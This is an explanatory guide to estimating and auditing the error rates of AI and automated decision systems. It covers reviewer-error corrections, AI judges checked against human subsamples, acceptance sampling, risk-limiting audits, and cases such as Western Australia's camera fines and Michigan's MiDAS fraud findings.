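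Even office C's result is uncertain, because finding 40 of 50 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate of about 66 to 90 per cent. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, particularly if whoever made them chose obvious mistakes. The office can reduce this problem by copying errors that it found late, through a complaint or an audit, since at least one reviewer missed those. It should also report results separately for each kind of error, because a reviewer who finds every misread income but no payments to the wrong person would still have a respectable average.

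## Estimating the true error rate from the review

Reviewers lower the reported error rate when they miss errors and raise it when they object to correct cases. An office that knows roughly how often its reviewers make each mistake can correct the rate.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers' *sensitivity* is the share of wrong cases that they mark as wrong, and their *specificity* is the share of correct cases that they accept. Planted cases can be used to estimate both.

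When reviewers mark a case as wrong, they have either caught a real error or raised a false alarm, so the rate they observe has two parts:

*observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)*

Solving this for the true rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which takes its name from two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

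Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 60 per cent examine 1,000 random claims and mark 30 of them, or 3 per cent, as wrong. The estimate of the true error rate then depends heavily on the reviewers' specificity.

| Specificity | Calculation | True error rate | What happened in the 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 / 0.60 | 5.0% | Reviewers caught 30 errors and missed 20 |
| 99% | 0.02 / 0.59 | 3.4% | They caught about 20, missed about 14 and raised 10 false alarms |
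| 97% | 0 / 0.57 | 0% | All 30 objections were false alarms |

One point of specificity makes this much difference because most claims are correct, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example from measuring how often users of the image-sharing platform Pinterest see content that breaks the rules. If 0.1 per cent of views go to such content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, about half of its flags are false alarms, and the measured rate is nearly double the true one.

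Planted cases are a poor way to measure very low false alarm rates. The housing allowance office's reviewers reported 15 errors, which gave an estimated error rate of 0.3 per cent. Reviewers who accepted all of 50 correct planted claims might still object to as many as 6 per cent of correct claims, 20 times the rate the office is trying to measure. Having a second person check the 15 reported errors against the original documents is easier and would take about two and a half hours. If all 15 are real, the office only has to adjust its estimate for the errors its reviewers missed.

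If those reviewers found 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated sensitivity is 80 per cent, and the estimate of 90 wrong claims in the quarter becomes 90 / 0.8, or about 113. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from 66 to 90 per cent, so the corrected figure could be from 100 to 136. That range does not include the uncertainty from sampling, which the correction also increases. In the first row of the table above, the margin grows from about 1.1 percentage points either way on the observed 3 per cent to about 1.8 on the corrected 5 per cent.

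Missed errors also weaken the evidence from a sample in which reviewers found no errors. If reviewers find 60 per cent of errors, 300 reviews provide only as much evidence as 180 perfect ones, so the upper bound on the error rate after 300 clean reviews is about 1.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

No formula can correct for a kind of error that reviewers never find. If reviewers catch almost none of one kind of error, the office should give them better evidence instead of correcting the rate.

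### Letting an AI judge grade every case

An AI judge, a second model that grades the first one's outputs, can grade far more cases than people can, but it also makes mistakes. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) criticises the common practice of testing a judge against experts on some convenient examples. If the grades agree often enough, researchers then rely on the judge alone.

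Kim proposes keeping the human reviews in the estimate. The judge grades every case, people grade a random subsample, and the differences between them show how far the judge's average is likely to be off. If a verdict of "wrong" counts as 1 and "right" as 0, the simplest version is:

*estimated error rate = judge's average over all cases + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the subsample*

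Suppose an office has 100,000 cases, and the judge flags 6 per cent of them as wrong. People review 1,000 at random without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge flagged the case | Judge passed the case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found an error | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| People found no error | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The judge wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the subsample and missed errors in 3 per cent, so on average its figure is 2 points too low. Adding 2 points to the judge's 6 per cent gives an estimate of 8 per cent. If the office had used the judge alone, it would have reported 6,000 wrong cases instead of about 8,000, and having the judge grade more cases would not have corrected the error.

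The human reviews alone also give 8 per cent here. Adding the judge makes the estimate more precise, because its margin depends on how often people and the judge disagree (4 per cent of cases) instead of how often people find an error (8 per cent):

*with the judge: 1.96 × √((0.04 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 1.2 points*

*people alone: 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) = 1.7 points*

The estimate improves because the formula corrects for some of the chance variation in the sample. If the random 1,000 had included 70 flagged cases instead of 60, people would probably have found too many errors for the sample to be representative. Because the judge graded all 100,000 cases, the office would know that the sample had unusually many flagged cases, and the formula would adjust for it. Without the judge, people would have to review about 1,860 cases to get a margin of 1.2 points.

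If people review mostly the cases the judge flagged, they will find more errors, but the estimate will be worse because most of the uncertainty is about errors among the 94 per cent of cases that the judge passed. If the office split its 1,000 reviews equally between flagged and passed cases and weighted the results correctly, the margin would rise to about 1.5 points.

Kim's full method also works when some cases are more likely to be selected than others, because it weights each difference to account for this. Statisticians call the method *doubly robust* because the estimate is valid if either the predictions of the human verdicts or the assumed chances of selection are correct. The office sets those chances itself, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

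### How many human reviews are enough

The number of human reviews needed depends on *R²*, the squared correlation between the judge's grades and people's. It is 0 if the judge's grades are no help in predicting people's grades, and 1 if they predict them perfectly. Suppose the office would need *T* reviews if it used people alone, and the judge grades *N* cases. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human reviews, *n*:

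*n = (1 − R²) / (1/T − R²/N)*

In Kim's main example, *T* is 200 and *R²* is 0.7. If the judge grades 2,000 cases, 65 human reviews are as informative as 200 without the judge. An office that can do 100 human reviews needs the judge to grade only 400 cases for the same precision.

Each additional case the judge grades removes fewer human reviews than the last, because *n* never falls below *T* × (1 − *R²*), which is 60 in this example. A poor judge, with a low *R²*, reduces the human work only slightly. To match 100 human reviews with an *R²* of 0.1, an office needs 95 if the judge grades 200 cases and 92 if it grades 400. With an *R²* of 0.8, the office needs 33 and 25, respectively. In the example of 100,000 cases, *R²* is about 0.49, so even an unlimited number of AI grades could only cut the human work by about half.

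A judge may be reliable on some questions and poor on others. Kim cites a study in which agreement between experts and AI models on 21 aspects of empathetic communication ranged from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.86. Kim therefore suggests using more human reviews where the judge is less reliable. For two groups of 500 cases, with an *R²* of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, the plan needs at least 94 human reviews, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second.

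The saving is modest, since the same formula gives about 101 reviews if every case is equally likely to be selected. Kim reports savings of up to 12.9 per cent when the judge is much better on one group, and barely 2 per cent when the gap is moderate. A bad split adds more reviews than a good one saves. For example, a split of 150 cases in the first group and 45 in the second takes 195 reviews to reach the same target.

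These small samples work better for measuring quality scores and common errors than rare errors. If 0.3 per cent of claims are wrong, a random sample of 65 has an 82 per cent chance of containing no errors, and reviewers would then learn nothing about what the judge misses. The office also has to estimate *R²* from a pilot study, and if its estimate is too high, it will plan too few human reviews.

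Kim treats the human grades as correct, so the result may still need the Rogan-Gladen correction. The 8 per cent in the example is an estimate of the error rate the reviewers would have found if they had examined all 100,000 cases. If they catch 60 per cent of errors and never mark a correct output as an error, the true rate is about 13.3 per cent.

### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

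Suppose the model and the judge both read files that have lost their last pages. The judge will approve incomes that the model got wrong because a payslip was missing. Reviewers who open the original files will notice the errors in their subsample, and the estimated error rate will rise. But if they also work from the shortened files, all three will agree on the wrong answer. Reviewers can also miss the errors if they see the judge's verdict first and defer to it.

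A shared error may also be too rare to appear in the subsample. If it affects 100 of 100,000 cases, there is a 37 per cent chance that a random sample of 1,000 will include none of them. If people and the judge then agree on all 1,000 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though, by the rule for clean samples, the judge could still be missing errors in up to 0.3 per cent of cases.

The method also fails if the subsample isn't random. If people in the earlier example had reviewed only flagged cases, they would have rejected one flag in six and lowered the estimate from 6 to 5 per cent. They would not have seen the errors that the judge missed, which bring the rate to 8 per cent. A change to the model, the judge or the judge's instructions calls for a new subsample.

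### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest has used an AI labeller to measure rule-breaking content every day for more than a year. Users may view tens of millions of items in a day, so the model labels only a random sample. Items with more views or higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled, and Pinterest weights the results to correct for this. According to Dobi and colleagues, AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times as fast.

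Before using the model to measure a type of violation, Pinterest compares the model's results with the majority of three human labels. It then keeps estimating the model's sensitivity and false alarm rate on subsamples drawn the same way as the main sample. Test examples chosen for convenience could give misleading figures, for instance if the content people see most is also the hardest to judge.

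Pinterest normally shows the model's rate uncorrected on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's and people's results is as large as the changes the team wants to detect. This policy is reasonable for following a trend, because a steady bias affects every day in much the same way. An office that reports how many people it wrongly fined should correct the figure every time, because readers will take it as a count of people.

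When violations are rare, labelling errors tend to raise the measured rate. So if the rate suddenly rises, Pinterest has the model relabel the same items, and experts check the ones that affected the result most. Many of the false alarms they find are borderline content, so the uncorrected rate may still reflect what users experience. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

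The measured rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues point out that people report only some of the harmful content they see, and that some users don't report content they sought out. An organisation that relied on user reports would therefore have a poor estimate of how much rule-breaking content people saw.

### Western Australia's seatbelt fines

Appeals against fines have a similar weakness, as Western Australia's seatbelt fines show. By 17 April 2026, the state had issued 53,890 fines, received 3,381 requests for review and cancelled 2,043 fines, according to the motoring site WhichCar.

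Reece Whitby, the minister for police and road safety, cited the withdrawal rate of under 4 per cent and said that "the vast majority of fines are accurate", as Bunch reported in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*. Critics cited the 60 per cent of challenges that had succeeded. Neither percentage measures the error rate among the 50,509 fines that nobody had challenged, so applying either one to all the fines requires an assumption about those.

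| Assumption about the 50,509 unchallenged fines | Fines the state should withdraw | Share of all fines |
|---|---|---|
| All of them are sound | 2,043 | 3.8% |
| One in ten is unsound | About 7,100 | 13% |
| They are as unsound as the challenged ones | About 32,600 | 60% |

The first assumption is unlikely because some drivers with a good case will pay anyway, and the last is unlikely because drivers with a good case have more reason to ask for a review. We can't tell from the appeals where the true figure lies between these extremes.

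The withdrawal rate also depends on how drivers and officials behave. In a later report, WhichCar reported more than 81,000 fines and about 5,700 successful challenges, or 7 per cent. The rate had nearly doubled, but this doesn't show that the cameras had become less accurate, because more drivers may have contested their fines and police prosecutors had begun to drop cases they did not expect to win.

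Comparing places is just as difficult. In Adelaide, the city council issued 31,373 AI-assisted parking fines in 2024–25, and drivers asked for 2,199 reviews. The council withdrew 563 fines, about 25 per cent of those challenged and 1.8 per cent of the total, according to techAU's *SA wants tickets on windscreens, not AI parking fines in the mail* (2026). Drivers in the two places challenged a similar share of fines, but challenges succeeded much more often in Western Australia, where the system may be less accurate or officials may be more lenient.

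### A withdrawn fine may have been correct

In *State waives over $1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras*, Smy quotes Whitby's explanation that the state had waived fines for some drivers who received several in quick succession, because they hadn't known that the cameras were detecting them. The AI may have been right every time in these cases.

Police prosecutors dropped hundreds of other cases because they had trouble proving that drivers knew their passengers were not wearing seatbelts properly. A photograph can show that a child's belt is under the arm, but not whether the driver had noticed.

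Some critics also accept that the cameras correctly detect what is happening in the car. In 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026), Ross Taylor of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group objects to fines for passengers who briefly let a belt slip while passing something to a baby. His complaint is mainly about the rule and how the state enforces it, and better image recognition would detect more of these cases.

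A legal fault can put correct fines in doubt as well. According to Head Topics, South Australian police discovered the fault in their speed camera tests after they withdrew a case against a motorcyclist accused of riding at 168 kilometres an hour in an 80 zone. In Canberra, about 13,000 fines were in doubt because officials had not added the word "seatbelt" to a legal document about the AI cameras. The head of the agency responsible said the question was whether courts could admit the evidence, not whether it was correct.

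He also said that courts had upheld all 20 of the seatbelt offences that drivers had contested. This is weak evidence about the other fines, because the 20 were not a random sample. Even if they had been, up to 14 per cent of the fines could still have been wrong.

Errors can remain hidden among fines that nobody contests. An independent review in England found that 154 speed cameras, which did not use AI, had wrongly activated 2,650 times between 2021 and 2025 because they failed to follow rapid changes in the displayed speed limit. Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026) reports that one motorist's dashcam footage revealed the fault. Tracy Westall, who led the review, wrote that the fault might otherwise have gone undetected.

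### What 400 random fines would show

Western Australia could settle much of the argument by reviewing 400 randomly chosen fines that nobody had challenged. The table shows what different results would mean for all 50,509, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes.

| Unsound fines among the 400 | Estimated rate | 95% range | Unsound fines among all 50,509 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Up to 0.75% | Up to about 380 |
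| 4 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.5% | About 150 to 1,300 |
| 20 | 5% | 3% to 8% | About 1,500 to 4,000 |
| 40 | 10% | 7% to 13% | About 3,500 to 6,600 |

If the reviewers found no unsound fines in the sample, that would be good evidence for the minister's claim. If they found 20, the estimate for the unchallenged group would be about 2,525. Adding the 2,043 that the state had already withdrawn gives about 4,570, or 8.5 per cent of all the fines.

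For each fine, reviewers should decide whether the photograph shows an offence and whether the state would have withdrawn the fine if the driver had asked. The first question tests the AI and the staff who approved its finding. To answer the second, reviewers need to know about any other fines the driver received that week, and the department should invite all 400 drivers to explain what happened. Without those explanations, reviewers would find misread photographs but miss many of the reasons challenges succeed.

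The department could mix in fines that it had already reviewed, so that the reviewers wouldn't know which were unchallenged. It should also correct the estimate for the reviewers' mistakes. If they recognise only 60 per cent of unsound fines and find none in a sample of 400, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.25 per cent, or about 630 fines.

At ten minutes each, the 400 reviews would take about 67 hours. By April the department had reviewed more than eight times that many fines at drivers' request. In *AI Camera Fines Dropped*, the opposition politician Freeman (2026) asked what the government would say to drivers who had simply paid, and the results would also help to answer that. She said that when she asked how many cases prosecutors were dropping, the minister declined to tell her, citing the complexity of the question.

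The sample would not show how many offences the AI missed, because, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras* page, the system permanently deletes images in which the AI finds no suspected offence.

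## Deciding when to stop, recheck and correct

An organisation that knows roughly how often its system goes wrong still has to decide whether to carry on, recheck past cases or switch the system off. As with the reference standard, it should write down which results will lead to which decision before anyone opens a case, because a manager who has already seen three errors may be tempted to set the limit at three.

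### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories use *acceptance plans* to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts, and an office can apply them to a week's decisions. A plan has two numbers, the sample size *n* and the highest acceptable number of errors *c*. Under the rule in *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the US standards agency NIST, a batch is rejected if the sample contains more than *c* defective items. In a benefits office, rejecting a batch would mean rechecking every claim in it.

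Suppose reviewers draw 200 claims at random from each batch of 5,000 and accept the batch if they find at most two errors. If a share *p* of the claims is wrong, the chance of acceptance is the chance of finding no errors, one error or two:

*chance of accepting = (1 − p)^200 + 200p(1 − p)^199 + 19,900p²(1 − p)^198*

The 19,900 is the number of ways to pick two claims out of 200. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the three terms add up to about 68 per cent, so the office rejects about a third of such batches. The table compares this plan with two others.

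| True error rate | Accepted: 200 reviews, up to 2 errors | Accepted: 200 reviews, no errors | Accepted: 600 reviews, up to 10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 37% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 68% | 13% | 96% |
| 2% | 24% | 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |

Allowing no errors in 200 reviews catches almost every bad batch, but it also rejects most batches with an error rate of 0.5 per cent. The office has to review more claims to reduce both kinds of mistake.

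A sampling plan must also suit the system's normal error rate. The US agricultural rules in *7 CFR Part 43* use plans that accept about 95 per cent of batches whose quality is just acceptable. By that standard, a plan that reviews 200 claims and accepts the batch if it finds up to two errors suits a system that gets about 0.4 per cent of claims wrong. If the system's normal error rate were 1 per cent, the office would recheck about one batch in three even though nothing had changed.

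Drawing a new sample whenever the old one fails undermines the plan. If the office retested every rejected batch once with a new sample, it would accept about 12 per cent, instead of 6 per cent, of batches with a 3 per cent error rate. Allowing a third sample would raise that to 17 per cent.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Rejecting a good batch wastes staff time, while accepting a bad one leaves people with wrong decisions. Rechecking a batch is worth the cost if the error rate is above a break-even point:

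*break-even error rate = cost of checking one case / harm done by one uncorrected error*

If checking a claim costs $8 in staff time and an uncorrected error does $400 of harm, the break-even error rate is 2 per cent. Either plan that allows some errors would then be reasonable, since both accept most batches with an error rate of 1 per cent and few with a rate of 3 per cent.

If the decision is an accusation of fraud and a wrong one does $8,000 of harm, the break-even rate falls to 0.1 per cent. A rule that allows up to two errors in 200 reviews would accept 92 per cent of batches with an error rate of 0.5 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a batch of 5,000 was below 0.1 per cent, reviewers would have to check about 2,250 cases and find no errors, so the office may as well have a person check every accusation before it goes out.

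The figure for harm is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. Writing it down at least lets others see what the office assumed.

### When one error is enough

Some errors justify stopping however rarely they occur. L-3 Fuzing & Ordnance Systems (2024), a weapons manufacturer, requires its suppliers to stop production of a part immediately if anyone finds a single critical defect in it. GD-OTS's *Inspection Sampling Plan C=0* (2021) has a milder rule, which requires the supplier to inspect the whole batch for a fault if one item in the sample has it.

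An office could treat a payment to the wrong person as a critical defect. The claimant number should make this error impossible, so one case is evidence that a safeguard has failed, and nobody knows how many other payments the failure affected. If one such payment is found in a random sample of 200, the true rate could be as high as 2.4 per cent. The office should list such errors in advance and name someone who can stop the system without asking permission.

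Stopping can do harm too, because claimants need the money for rent. The office could hold only the automatic payments that the fault might affect and have officers decide those claims by hand.

A plan for stopping a system also needs a rule for restarting it. The US military standard *MIL-STD-1916* allows a return from tightened to normal inspection only after the manufacturer has corrected the cause and inspectors have accepted five batches in a row. If reviewers checked 200 claims per batch and accepted up to two errors, a system that still got 1 per cent of claims wrong would pass five times in a row only about 14 per cent of the time.

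### Risk-limiting audits

Reviewing more cases after a disappointing sample is legitimate if the rule allows for it from the start. Election officials do this in a *risk-limiting audit*, which checks a reported winner against the paper ballots. They draw ballots at random until the evidence for the reported result is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result.

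The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported winner actually lost. It is not the chance that the final result is wrong, as Lindeman and Stark (2012) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. With a risk limit of 10 per cent, the audit has at least a 90 per cent chance of correcting a wrong result, and it cannot overturn a right one.

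In their simplest example, a candidate reportedly won 60 per cent of the vote. Officials keep a running score, *T*, which starts at 1.

1. They draw a ballot at random.
2. If it is for the reported winner, they multiply *T* by 1.18. If it is for anyone else, they multiply *T* by 0.82.
3. If *T* is above 9.9, they stop and confirm the result. If *T* is below 0.011, they count everything. Otherwise they draw another ballot.

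Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would raise *T* to 10.15 and end the audit. If the vote was a tie, half the ballots multiply *T* by 1.18 and half by 0.82, which averages 1. A score that does not grow on average has at most about a one in ten chance of reaching ten times its starting value, which gives the audit its 10 per cent risk limit. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even smaller.

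The number of ballots an election audit has to check depends mainly on how close the result is. Lindeman and Stark expect an audit to take 120 ballots if the winner really has 60 per cent of the vote, and 3,860 if the winner has 52 per cent. The number of votes cast hardly matters. Checking about 97 of California's 13.7 million ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's win there in 2008.

If the voting system reports how it read each ballot, officials can compare its readings with the paper and check fewer ballots. When the winner leads by 5 per cent of all ballots cast, checking 96 ballots is enough if none shows a discrepancy. If the system missed a vote for a loser on one of them, officials must check 28 more. If it gave a loser's vote to the winner, they must check 140 more. The rule gives this second error more weight because a working system should almost never make it, so it suggests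 a serious fault.

### From ballots to AI decisions

A benefits office could use the same kind of running score to test whether fewer than 2 per cent of last month's decisions were wrong. Suppose it expects an error rate of about 0.5 per cent. Each correct decision multiplies *T* by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. The office accepts the month's decisions when *T* reaches 20, which gives a risk limit of 5 per cent (1/20).

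| Errors found so far | Reviews needed to accept the month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 198 |
| 1 | 290 |
| 2 | 382 |

If *T* has not reached 20 after, say, 1,000 reviews, staff recheck the whole month. A fixed sample of 149 reviews with no errors could support the same conclusion as *T* reaching 20, so being able to continue sampling adds about 50 reviews when reviewers find no errors.

The method relies on conditions that elections usually meet but AI systems often don't. Lindeman and Stark assume that each ballot has a correct reading under rules that officials set before the audit, so a full recount settles the result. Rechecking every medical note would not settle questions on which clinicians reasonably differ. The method therefore suits only factual questions, such as whether the dose in the note is the dose the doctor prescribed.

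A full recheck also requires evidence for every case. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit may be theatre if officials cannot show that the ballots are complete and unaltered. A camera program that deletes the images its AI rejects could check a sample before deletion, but if the sample showed too many wrong rejections, the program could not recheck the images it had already deleted.

The greatest difference is that an election audit can ignore errors that do not change the winner, whereas each fine is a separate outcome for the driver who receives it. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) takes the election approach further by checking only whether the winning party really had a majority of seats. In simulations, this cut the number of ballots inspected by almost a thousandfold compared with checking every seat the party had reportedly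 won.

Texas uses software to score many written answers in its state exams, and it rechecks some scores where an error is likely to change a student's outcome. Since the 2025–26 school year, the state has automatically rescored the essay of any student whose reading result is within one point of the next performance level, according to a school district quoted in KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it leaves out students who lost several points to scoring errors.

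Texas school districts can ask for a test to be rescored, and they pay $50 if the score does not change. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that districts made 64,489 requests that spring and that more than 13,300 reading scores rose after review. Computers had given 58 per cent of the scores that rose, and people had given 42 per cent. Since districts chose which tests to submit, these figures do not show whether computers or people make more mistakes.

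### The look-back, step by step

When a review or complaint reveals a fault, the office has to correct that case and find everyone else the fault affected. Suppose a parser update on 1 June began saving yearly incomes as monthly ones, and an officer notices on 19 June. The office decides about 330 claims a day.

1. The office contains the fault. It returns to the old parser or sends claims to officers, and pauses any debt collection based on the affected records. It also suspends automatic deletion of the evidence, as far as the law allows.
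2. Staff find the cause. They run stored raw outputs through both versions of the parser and confirm that the new one produces the error. Until they can reproduce it, they may be fixing the wrong step.
3. They list every affected record. The audit trail's version numbers and timestamps identify about 6,000 claims that the faulty parser processed. If staff narrow the list to claims with two income figures, they should also check a random sample of the claims they left out.
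4. They redo the cases from the original documents, using the rates and rules that applied on the day. Dividing every recorded income by 12 would be quicker but would damage the records that were right.
5. They correct copies held by others, such as the bank, a debt collector or another agency, and any decision that relied on the wrong entry.
6. They tell the people concerned what went wrong, what has changed and how to object. They should check addresses first and follow up letters that come back.
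7. They keep the old entry visible, marked as wrong, with the date and reason for the correction. Otherwise nobody could later explain why the office refused a claim that now looks valid.

The order can change when harm is continuing. For example, a claimant facing eviction should not have to wait until staff have worked through all 6,000 files.

In September 2026, after experts gave about 27,200 Texas students more credit for short answers, officials said they would update the affected schools' ratings without waiting for appeals. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that one district rose from 79 points to 80, enough for a B. The automated software had not scored any of these answers, but correcting an AI score would also require updating the ratings that depend on it.

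### The Massachusetts essays

In 2025, a fault in AI scoring gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state exams. A teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some pupils' marks did not fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, read three of the essays. One mark was off by one point, another was off by two, and she gave the third essay six points out of seven where the software had given zero, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

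The school district told the state, and the state's contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. The state also rechecked the spread of scores in randomly chosen batches. This was a sound precaution, because a fault that one teacher notices may have affected other pupils in a different way. The state described the cause only as a temporary technical issue and said it had been resolved by early August.

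People also rescore 10 per cent of the essays to compare their scores with the AI's. The state says reports from school districts revealed the fault, and its account does not mention any warning from this second scoring. If the 10 per cent was a random sample, it should have included about 140 of the affected essays. Human scorers may well have given some of them the right mark without anyone noticing a pattern.

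Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10 per cent might be too little. A larger share would correct more individual marks, but 75,000 second scores should be plenty to detect a fault like this one. However, 140 bad scores are only 0.19 per cent of 75,000, so they would hardly change the average agreement between the AI and people. A rule that someone must investigate every gap of four points or more would be much more likely to catch an essay that the AI scored zero and a person scored six.

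The state also relied on districts to check preliminary results. Its *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gave them from 6 to 11 August to report discrepancies. Like complaints, these reports are less likely to reveal errors in someone's favour, such as marks that are too high.

### Michigan's late look-back

Michigan's unemployment agency is an example of what happens when past decisions are rechecked late. Its MiDAS system, which did not use machine learning, began accusing claimants of fraud automatically in October 2013. It followed fixed rules that the agency had programmed as "logic trees", according to the court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* on FindLaw. For example, it found claimants guilty of fraud if they did not return a questionnaire.

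A finding became final if the claimant did not object within 30 days. Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency sent many notices to old addresses, so people never saw them. The penalty was four times the benefits paid, so a claimant who had received $10,000 was billed $50,000 plus interest. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but this left earlier findings uncorrected. It first re-examined 22,427 of them, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 (93 per cent) were not fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the result in December 2016, 16 months after the automatic findings stopped. At the time, a member of Congress was calling for a review of every case.

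The agency finished that wider review in August 2017. It covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency had made the finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

Kohl applies the 93 per cent to all of the more than 60,000 findings, but the full review does not support this because the early cases were not representative of the rest. The human investigators were not a reliable safeguard, since the agency later reversed almost half of the findings they had handled.

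It also matters what counted as an error. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for weeks when the person had not earned them. The agency was judging its own work, so an outside reviewer might have reached a different figure.

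Sampling would have revealed the problem almost immediately. If 85 per cent of the computer's findings were wrong, three random cases would have included at least one wrong finding more than 99 per cent of the time. Instead, the system ran for almost two years. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people who had sued waited until January 2024 for a court to approve a $20 million settlement.

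## Outside audits and legal duties to keep and show records

When Michigan's unemployment agency rechecked its own fraud findings, it chose which cases to reopen first and decided what counted as an error. The people it had accused had to trust that it judged every case fairly. An outside auditor reads the same files under the same rules, but has no stake in the result and can refuse to let the operator pick the cases.

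### The access an auditor needs

An organisation can measure its own error rate as precisely as anyone else can, but it can't easily convince others that it included the awkward cases and judged them strictly. An auditor needs the right access to check whether it did.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs and the evidence behind them | Judge each case afresh and find the step that failed | The auditor sees a wrong entry but can't tell whether the AI or a later program caused it |
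| The right to draw the sample | Pick cases by chance from a complete list | Staff offer the cases with the tidiest files |
| The system of record itself | Look up what the entry says today | Staff supply a copy that predates an overnight change |

The auditor should check that the list of cases is complete before drawing a sample from it. Suppose a benefits office decided 30,000 claims last quarter but gives the auditor a list of 29,400, because 600 claims went through an older program that everyone had forgotten. If half of those 600 decisions are wrong, those errors alone affect 1 per cent of all claims, and no sample from the list would include any of them. The auditor should compare the list with a count from another source, such as the number of claimants who uploaded documents.

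A fair draw could then work as follows.

1. The office saves the full list and gives the auditor its hash, so that nobody can change the list unnoticed.
2. The auditor rolls dice to get the starting value for the random number generator. Until then, neither side can know which cases will come up.
3. A program draws 300 cases.
4. The office has three days to produce the evidence for each one.
5. The auditor looks up the entries in the register and judges the cases without seeing the office's own reviews.

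Some files will probably be missing. If the office produces 288 of the 300 files and the auditor finds errors in two of them, the error rate is 0.7 per cent among the files produced, but 4.7 per cent among all 300 if the 12 missing cases are also wrong. The auditor should publish both figures, since leaving out the missing cases would reward the office for losing its records.

### Checking the procedure or repeating the decisions

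Many audits check that a procedure exists and that staff follow it. An auditor can also take a sample of finished cases, work out the right answer from the original evidence and compare it with the record. This second method, called *re-performance*, can produce an error rate, unlike a check of procedure.

The audit of Victoria's camera program shows how much the choice of method matters. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office relied on documents, interviews and observation to find that the image checks work as intended, but it tested how the police choose camera sites by checking the records for a sample of 33 sites. It found that 15 had no accident records, although the police gave accident history as the reason for 90 per cent of the sites they recommended. It also found eight cases in which the police had recorded the wrong criterion. The police said they had reviewed their documentation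 in 2025, but the auditors still found the evidence insufficient.

The 33 sites are a small sample. If the auditors drew them at random, the true share without accident records could be about 30 to 60 per cent. A missing record also doesn't prove that a site was a bad choice. Even so, the finding is specific enough for the police to act on and for someone to retest next year.

The same approach would work for the fines. Auditors could draw 300 infringements at random, judge the photographs themselves and count how often they disagreed with the police. If they never disagreed, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1,900 of the 188,493 infringements were wrong.

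### What the US tax inspector found

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* covers five AI systems that the US tax agency (the IRS) classes as high-impact and uses to help select work for its staff. For the report, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, examined documents rather than decisions. Targeted News Service gives the report's number as 2026-208-059 and its date as 24 September 2026.

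Four of the five IRS AI use cases had no documents showing how anyone had tested their data quality. IRS staff told the inspectors they had done the checks, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Two of the five also had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments that followed older guidance, ExecutiveGov reports.

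The finding means that nobody outside the teams can confirm what the staff said. It doesn't show that the data were poor or that the systems selected the wrong taxpayers. A system with extensive test documents would pass this kind of audit even if it made bad selections.

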